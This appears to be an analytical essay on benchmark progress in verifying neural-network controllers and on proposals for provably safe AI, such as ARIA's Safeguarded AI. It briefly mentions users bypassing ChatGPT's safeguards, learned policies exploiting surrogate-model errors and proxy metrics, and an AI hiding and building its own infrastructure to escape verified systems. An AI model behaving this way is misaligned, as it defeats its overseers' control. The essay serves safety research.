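In 2019, the first year ARCH-COMP included neural controllers, three tools tried five problems. They verified fewer than two each on average (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, 2024). In 2026, CROWN-Reach alone had at least one proof for nine of the twelve problems, including collision avoidance, where it proved three of eight cases.

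Most of that progress came before 2024. The next table combines the 2024 results with those for 2023 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*), 2025 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*) and 2026 (Sasaki and colleagues). A task is one controller with one specification, except that collision avoidance counts as eight tasks (four climb rates, each with two rules for the pilot's choice). A task is open if no tool proved or refuted it from the full initial set. The last three columns give the largest values among verified tasks.

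| Year | Tools | Problems | Tasks | Verified | Falsified | Open | Neurons | States | Control steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3 | 5 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 500 | 12 | 50 |
| 2024 | 5 | 12 | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 500 | 12 | 50 |
| 2025 | 5 | 12 | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 500 | 12 | 50 |
| 2026 | 4 | 12 | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 500 | 12 | 50 |

The count leaves out GoTube, a statistical tool that took part only in 2024.

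The 2023 problems were the same ten as in 2022, and two of the three tools verified more of them than the year before. The rise from 10 to 14 verified tasks in 2024 overstates the progress, because two of the four new proofs are for the robot navigation problem, which was new that year, and the other two are for a single and a double pendulum whose specifications had changed. In 2023, CORA showed that the single pendulum's controller violated its specification. The participants then lowered the highest starting angle from 1.2 to 1.175 radians, and CORA verified the new version.

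None of the four proofs settled spacecraft docking, the only task that was open in 2023. It is still open, and the only other open task is the cart and pole, which the competition added in 2024.

CROWN-Reach settled all 21 of the other tasks in its first year, so other tools could then raise the total only by solving one of the last two. CORA did improve in 2025, when it verified the navigation controller that had ordinary training. The proof took 423 seconds and repeated splitting, whereas in 2024 CORA had stopped without a proof after 8 seconds. CROWN-Reach had already verified the same controller in 130 seconds.

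### Faster on the same problems

Since 2023, all tools have run on a shared platform, which makes their times easier to compare from year to year. The next table gives times in seconds for tasks that did not change. A dash means there is no comparable result.

| Tool and task | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, four-rotor drone | 358 | 215 | 30 | 33 | 11× |
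| CORA, TORA with ReLU | 25 | 15 | 9.7 | 9.0 | 2.8× |
| CROWN-Reach, four-rotor drone | – | 3,465 | 3,485 | 3,466 | none |
| JuliaReach, TORA with ReLU | 1,500 | 184 | 232 | 66 | 23× |
| JuliaReach, simple car | 61 | 37 | 16 | 7.1 | 8.6× |
| JuliaReach, double pendulum (less robust) | – | 1,520 | 2,399 | 825 | 1.8× |
| NNV, TORA with sigmoid | 4,074 | 411 | 118 | – | 34× |

Some of these gains came from better settings rather than better methods. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues highlight JuliaReach's eightfold speed-up on TORA in 2024. Between the two rounds, JuliaReach's developers had raised the permitted numerical error from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.03 and cut the order of the Taylor expansion in time from eight to three. The looser calculation was still accurate enough for a proof. CORA's largest gain on the drone came in 2025, after its developers tuned the settings for every problem.

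JuliaReach's settings for TORA, the simple car and the double pendulum have stayed the same since 2024, so its later speed-ups reflect the software itself. The double pendulum took 25 minutes in 2024, 40 in 2025 and 14 in 2026, so the gain over two years is less than twofold. Sasaki and colleagues explain that updates to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code considerably, which was one reason for rewriting the Taylor-model libraries.

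A faster tool can verify larger systems, but the increase is much smaller than the speed-up. A tool that is ten times faster can cut about three more state dimensions in half in the same time, because halving three dimensions produces eight times as many boxes. The work in an accurate calculation over an unrolled loop grows with the square of the number of control steps, so ten times the speed allows only about three times as many steps.

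One second of plasma control on TCV has 200 times as many steps as the drone proof. If tools keep getting ten times faster every three years, as CORA did on the drone, closing that gap would take about seven years with work proportional to the number of steps, or about 14 years with work proportional to its square. Both figures assume that the computed sets stay accurate over the longer horizon and that the plant is no harder to verify than the drone. Neither is a forecast, because the second assumption is false for TCV and CORA's time on the drone has not improved since 2025.

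Running the same calculation faster also wouldn't solve the docking problem. CORA finished its attempt in 74 seconds in 2023 and 95 seconds in 2026, but both times the computed set grew too large to be useful.

### What the scores miss

The problems limit what the competition can measure. Participants choose them in an online forum, and Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that the choice involves compromises and may favour some tools. No network in the collection has had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers since at least 2023, so a tool that could verify a policy with 10,000 neurons would get no credit for it. The lack of growth in network size is therefore weak evidence of how large a network the tools can verify.

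It is more informative about states and control steps, because the collection does contain a harder case. The cart needs 500 steps, ten times as many as the longest complete proof, and no tool has verified it from the full initial set in three rounds. CORA has made some progress that the verdicts don't show. In 2024, it verified the cart from a smaller initial set of unstated size in 26 seconds. In 2025, it took 241 seconds for a set with 40% of the full width in each dimension. The published plots suggest that this set was considerably larger than the 2024 one.

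A complete proof for the cart may now be feasible. Splitting the full initial set into three pieces per dimension would give 81 boxes of a size that CORA can verify. If each took as long as the one CORA verified in 2026, the proof would take about five hours. States near the edge of the set could be harder to verify, or could violate the specification. GoTube verified the full initial set in 40 seconds, though with only 90% confidence, which is some evidence against a violation. According to its developers, GoTube can handle long horizons because it doesn't carry errors from one time step to the next.

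Docking is also closer to being solved than its record suggests. In 2023, JuliaReach could prove the specification for starting positions within a square 2 metres wide and velocities within 0.01 m/s of zero. A year later it covered the full range of positions, a square 36 metres wide, and velocities up to 0.14 m/s. This made the verified set more than 60,000 times as large by volume (18 × 18 × 14 × 14), but it has not grown since. For the drone, the set that JuliaReach can verify has stayed the same in all four rounds.

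Published verdicts can also change while the underlying results stay the same. The 2024 results list JuliaReach's proofs for the drone and the spacecraft as "verified", with a note that they use a small initial set. In 2025 and 2026, the same two entries are listed as "unknown", so a simple count of verified entries would suggest that JuliaReach had got worse.

A better measure would record the largest initial set and the longest horizon that each tool can handle on each problem. It would show progress while a problem is still unsolved, and would continue to show it after tools exceed the size of the original task.

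### Open-loop tools and certificates

VNN-COMP scores are also hard to compare over time. Some teams remove problems that older methods can solve, so a tool could improve every year and still solve the same percentage. The 2026 winner scored 94%, which leaves little room for scores to rise.

Tools in the open-loop competition have reached VGG-16, which has 138 million weights and biases, while the closed-loop competition's collection still has a limit of a thousand neurons. Better open-loop tools help CROWN-Reach and immrax bound the policy, but they don't improve the calculation for the plant.

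Stability certificates have improved faster, though again more in computing time than in the number of states. In 2024, Yang and colleagues' proof for the lidar drone took 8.9 hours to verify, and Shi and colleagues' proof later that year took 0.8 hours. Both teams used α,β-CROWN for the final proof, so much of the gain probably came from training networks that were easier to verify.

The largest number of states in a formally verified system rose only from eight in 2024 to ten in 2026. Even this small increase is not a reliable trend, because the 2024 result is a Lyapunov proof and the 2026 result is a contraction proof about a different model.

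### Growth of the policies on real machines

Neural controllers for tokamak coils have not grown steadily. The TCV policy of 2022 has about 261,000 weights and biases, the DIII-D policy of 2025 about 39,000, and the EXL-50U policy of 2026 about 198,000. The machines and tasks differ, so these figures don't establish a downward trend either.

For these controllers, neither the verified scale nor the deployed scale has changed much. The largest network verified from a full initial set is still TORA's ReLU controller, with about 20,800 weights and biases. The TCV policy has about 13 times as many, as it did in 2023. In control steps, the gap for one second on TCV is still a factor of 200. Nath and colleagues' 100-step proof from 2025 halves that factor, but only for a policy with 16 neurons.

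Google's RT-1 (2022), a robot policy that works from camera images and written instructions, has about 35 million parameters. The largest version of its successor, RT-2 (2023), has 55 billion because Google built it from a model already trained on images and text from the web. That is about 2.6 million times as many parameters as TORA's ReLU controller has. The increase from RT-1 to RT-2 came from a change of method, so an annual growth rate based on it would be misleading. Later policies are not always larger. OpenVLA, an open policy from 2024, has 7 billion parameters.

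These robot policies make far fewer decisions than a plasma controller. The largest RT-2 model issues one to three commands per second, so a one-minute task takes at most 180 steps, fewer than the cart problem. The network, the number of inputs and the plant are harder obstacles to verification. An image has thousands of pixel values, and no short set of equations describes a kitchen full of objects. Even a large increase in the number of steps that tools can verify would therefore do little to make these robots verifiable.

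### What could speed up verification

The ARCH competition's results may understate what current tools can do, because its server specification lists no GPU. But a GPU would speed up only part of CROWN-Reach's work on the drone, since the tool computes the drone's motion on the CPU.

Changing the training method has sped up verification more than three years of work on the tools. CORA verified the drone about 11 times as fast in 2026 as in 2023. In the 2026 navigation problem, it verified the policy trained on whole sets about 180 times as fast as the policy with ordinary training. The two comparisons involve different robots, and the second rests on a single pair of networks. But engineers about to train a new policy could use such a method without waiting for better tools.

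In 2024, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues planned to add harder problems whose plants combine continuous motion with sudden switches between sets of equations. Tokamaks need such models because a power supply can get stuck and a protection system can intervene. The next two rounds reused the existing twelve problems instead. Sasaki and colleagues argue that keeping the problems stable allows comparisons between years, but they also call for larger networks, richer plants and more difficult specifications.

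The 2024 organisers also wanted to compare tools on unseen problems, with no chance to tune the settings. That would test how well a tool works for an engineer with a new controller. The 2025 and 2026 rounds did not include such a comparison, and the speed-ups from tuning suggest that untuned tools could do noticeably worse.

Vibecheck's developers built the verifier in two months with Claude Code, and it reached 97% of the winner's score in VNN-COMP 2026. This is the clearest evidence so far that AI can speed up work on verifiers.

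This shows that a small team with an AI coding tool can quickly build a verifier close to the best available. It is weaker evidence that AI can extend what can be verified, because the team entered a field with many published methods and public benchmarks. The competition also gave the team a clear target, with problems in a standard format and automatic scoring.

Closed-loop verification has less of this support. All four tools in the 2026 ARCH competition had taken part before. Its organisers distribute plant models as program code and specifications in a plain text file, and have said since 2024 that a standard format could make it easier for new tools to enter. Much of the software is public, so a new team would not have to write everything itself. CROWN-Reach, for example, combines two existing libraries, one for neural networks and one, Flow\*, for the motion of the plant. An AI coding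 tool could probably help build and test more such combinations.

If new verifiers take months instead of years to write, checking that they are sound becomes more important. VNN-COMP penalises wrong answers, but the organisers can only detect a false proof if someone finds a counterexample. The ARCH competition doesn't rank its participants or deduct points. Each tool could output its computed sets and the bounds behind them, so that a much simpler program could check every step. Engineers would then need to trust that checker instead of all the code that found the proof.

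AI systems that write mathematical proofs might help more with the plant than with the network. For TCV, someone would have to prove a bound on the plasma model's error over a whole region of states. The same proof could serve many policies, provided they all kept the plasma within that region. But it would only bound the error relative to a more detailed model, and engineers would still need measurements from the machine to establish how far that model can be wrong.

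## What does the gap imply for proposals for guaranteed-safe AI?

Some researchers want developers to prove that a powerful AI system is safe before deploying it. The control results count against the most ambitious version of this idea, a proof covering everything a general AI system might do in the physical world. They count less against narrower versions, in which a tool checks a program, plan or small controller that the AI has produced.

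### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of proposals with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either as a proof or as an upper limit on the probability of failure.

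Closed-loop verification of a controller has the same structure, with the plant model as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the world model to over-approximate where feasible, so that it includes every future effect that matters to the specification.

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence that a system is safe. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

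The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The last column of the table gives an estimated grade for the proof for the ARCH competition's four-rotor drone.

| Component | Lowest level | Highest level | Drone proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: assumptions implicit in the training data | 5: no model, because the specification covers all possible worlds | about 3: equations that experts can audit |
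| Specification | 0: none | 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts | 3: a hand-written limit on altitude |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 10: a sound bound, with a proof that people can read and check | 9: a sound proof |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require a verifier of level 8 or above, and the drone proof already meets that standard. The proof's world model falls short of level 4, which calls for a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical laws. The neural surrogates of the EXL-50U tokamak would be at level 1, which covers black-box simulators learned from data.

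Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a related proposal in their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems*. As Dalrymple and colleagues summarise it, engineers would start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and reveals tampering. They would then combine these into larger systems whose proofs build on those of the parts. Possible products include DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in permitted places.

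Tegmark and Omohundro would also replace neural networks with ordinary code where possible. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted its algorithm as Python code, and his team used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly. This resembles distilling a policy into a decision tree, but addition has an exact specification, and verifying it requires no model of the physical world.

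### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed and first directed. Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI*, an early funding notice, describes a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The aim was to provide the kind of safety guarantees people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

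ARIA planned to test the gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were to develop quantitative guarantees for such applications.

In late 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million machine-learning project to build the AI for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the required abilities anyway. ARIA instead expanded its work on verification tools, which had focused on controlling physical systems.

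The programme then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and prioritised cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million. The first-round projects on physical systems continue to their scheduled end.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann keeps physical systems as a later goal. One example is a main controller with a runtime monitor and a backup controller, where the proof covers all three together. The programme ends in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* still includes theoretical work on proofs that a controller meets its specification in a given world model.

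This change of direction is weak evidence about whether neural controllers can be verified, because ARIA's stated reasons are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber threats. Ammann also considers early international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. But she acknowledges that finding a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable.

### The sceptical argument

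The control results suggest the following argument against proofs for general AI:

1. In the 2026 ARCH competition, the largest plant with a complete proof had 12 states. Its policy had 192 neurons and the proof covered 50 control steps.
2. General AI systems have billions of weights, accept almost any text or image, and can affect the world for years.
3. The work of verification grows steeply with the size of the problem.
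4. Nobody has an accurate mathematical model of the people, organisms and institutions that such a system would affect.
5. Proofs that a general AI system will act safely in the world are therefore far off.

The first three premises form an objection about scale, which better algorithms and faster computers could weaken. The fourth is an objection about missing world models, and it would support the conclusion even with unlimited computing power.

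Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects mainly that the necessary world models are missing. He expects at best "guarantees about rough approximations of such behavior, over short periods of time". That fairly describes a proof about five seconds of drone flight in a 12-equation model.

One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software had no internal faults, but this proof didn't cover the landing itself. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

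For biological threats, he points to a 2022 simulation of a single simplified cell that covered only 20 minutes of the cell's life. He argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a whole body for years, starting from detailed measurements of that body. *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly estimates that proofs about such threats are about a thousand years of microbiology away.

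A commenter on Dickson's post objects that he is attacking a straw man. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a machine that refuses to make certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a human body. This is a fair reply for known pathogens. But in the same paper they propose an AI that verifies that the risk from any given DNA sequence is below a set limit, and Dickson's objection applies to that proposal.

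### What the control evidence supports

The evidence for the scale objection is mixed. Larger policies can make a closed loop harder to verify, but the number of neurons alone doesn't rule out verifying the TCV policy, and the plant was the bigger source of error in the CLIPPER tests.

The numbers of states and control steps are harder limits. But they mainly depend on how complex the controlled system is and how long a period the proof must cover, so they would remain a problem even if the AI were small.

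The tokamak evidence supports the objection about missing world models more strongly. Engineers built TCV, fitted it with sensors and know the main physical laws that govern it, yet no one has proven a limit on their simulator's error. A model of human society would be far harder to build and check. However, few teams may have tried to prove such a limit for a tokamak, which would weaken this evidence.

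In the comments on Dickson's post, Omohundro replies that physics already has a complete theory of everyday phenomena. Another commenter offers to bet against this at "pretty high odds" and argues that nobody can calculate most everyday phenomena from the theory anyway. That bet wouldn't settle how far verification can go. At TCV, for example, engineers can't get the plasma's present resistance or pressure profile from known laws alone, and they must still simplify the equations to solve them.

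Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would be dangerous only in a world predictable enough to model. This argument may have a gap, because the learned controllers use feedback to correct errors as they arise and so can succeed with a model too inaccurate for a proof. An AI could likewise be effective even if nobody has a model good enough to guarantee its safety.

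### Checking the output

The first reply to the sceptics is that it is enough to check the large network's outputs, without verifying the network itself. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, any AI system can be used, however opaque, if a verifier approves its outputs before they take effect. Omohundro proposes that infrastructure refuse an AI's request unless the AI supplies a proof that the request obeys the rules.

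The control evidence supports this approach, since Nath and colleagues used it to keep a large path planner out of their proof. But each new path needs its own proof, which can take far longer than the flight.

For an unstable machine such as a tokamak, the AI's output also can't be a fixed list of commands, because small errors grow unless feedback corrects them. The AI would have to propose a feedback controller, and the verifier would again have to check the closed loop, though perhaps with a much smaller network.

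With a runtime shield, the proof likewise doesn't have to cover the large policy, but the shield still needs a safe set calculated from a world model. Proofs about software that acts on other systems need a world model too. A commenter on Dickson's post gives the example of a program whose harmless-looking requests trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. Ruling this out would require a model of that server that includes the bug.

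Dalrymple and colleagues suggest making verification easier by approving a system for a limited time. If the verifier can't approve it again, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode. This suits a machine that can stop safely at any moment, but an unstable plasma can't always be shut down safely.

### AI-written proofs and provable designs

Another reply is that AI will do much of the work. Dalrymple and colleagues propose training an AI to write proofs while interacting only with a proof checker. People wouldn't have to trust the AI or understand its proofs, because they could rely on the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code. Dickson doubts that AI will help enough before it becomes dangerous.

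Vibecheck's rapid development shows that AI can already speed up work on verification tools. But an AI can't prove a false specification, and it can't replace measurements of how a real machine differs from its model.

Ammann places particular hope in neural certificates, such as learned Lyapunov functions, because they should be much cheaper to check than to find. Omohundro illustrates the general idea with a mass on a spring, whose energy

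E = ½mv² + ½kx²

stays constant. Since neither term can be negative, the distance x can never exceed √(2E/k), and no simulation is necessary to show it.

For neural controllers, however, checking can take most of the computing time. Checking every state in the region took nearly all of it for Yang and colleagues' lidar drone, and Shi and colleagues reduced the share spent on checking by moving some of the work into training. The small, quick check that Ammann describes therefore needs both a learned function and a compact proof that the function has the right properties everywhere.

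Omohundro also suggests designing systems to be verifiable, instead of trying to verify whatever developers build. The gains from set-based training and from training policies together with their certificates are good evidence for this approach.

Engineers can sometimes make the plant easier to verify too, for example by choosing a less elongated plasma, but they give up some performance. That fits the complaint in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that provable systems would be uncompetitive. Wide safety margins, like the one in the ARCH cruise-control problem, also trade performance for easier verification.

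Omohundro compares provable AI to bridges, which engineers build with confidence by following precise design rules. Those rules work partly because they include generous safety margins. An AI system that must perform as well as its competitors may have less room for such margins.

### Probabilistic guarantees

Dickson often treats a guarantee as a claim that failure is impossible, but Dalrymple and colleagues also accept limits on its probability. They give a simple rule for an imperfect world model. If a policy provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the policy should meet the specification in reality with probability at least

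(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This holds if ε also limits the chance of an error at each step given that none has occurred before. For ε = 0.1%, the guaranteed chance of no error is 95% over 50 steps, 61% over 500 and less than 0.01% over the 10,000 steps in one second of TCV control. Raising it to 99% for that second would require an ε of about one in a million.

Scoring whole runs avoids this multiplication, but demonstrating a very low failure rate still takes many trials. By the formula for failure-free runs, it would take about 6.9 million independent runs to show with 99.9% confidence that fewer than one run in a million fails. These could be run in simulation, but the result would then apply to the simulator. The trials would also have to resemble later use, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create new situations itself.

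Probabilistic guarantees are therefore realistic for a machine that does the same task many times and whose occasional failures are acceptable. They are much harder to obtain against a rare catastrophe, where even one failure may be too many and there is little relevant data.

### Where the comparison breaks down

General AI is harder to verify than a controller in ways that the ARCH results don't measure. "Harm" has no agreed definition, so it can't be measured the way a drone's altitude can. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable substitute can stop tracking what people care about once an AI optimises for it. Learned policies can exploit errors in a surrogate model in much the same way.

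Human behaviour also makes the world model harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a range of possible human behaviour and proving safety for all of it. In the ARCH competition, no tool fully did this, even for the single pilot in the collision-avoidance problem.

In other respects, general AI can be easier to verify. Much of what it produces is code, and a program's behaviour follows exact rules that a proof can use directly. Verification can also take a week before anyone runs the program, while a shield on TCV must finish within 50 microseconds. Ammann points to seL4, a formally verified operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by testers when it ran on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

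ARIA's cybersecurity projects are closer to this kind of problem than to plasma control. In its funding call, ARIA asks teams to state their assumptions about attackers, prove the key security properties of their software and let a separate team try to break it. Success would show that AI can extend verification to larger programs, but it wouldn't supply the missing models of physical systems or people.

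Verified software would also limit only what an AI can do through the systems that software protects. In the discussion of Dickson's post, Omohundro acknowledges that an AI could hide and build its own infrastructure elsewhere. His long-term design would require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he considers the period before that is in place the most dangerous.
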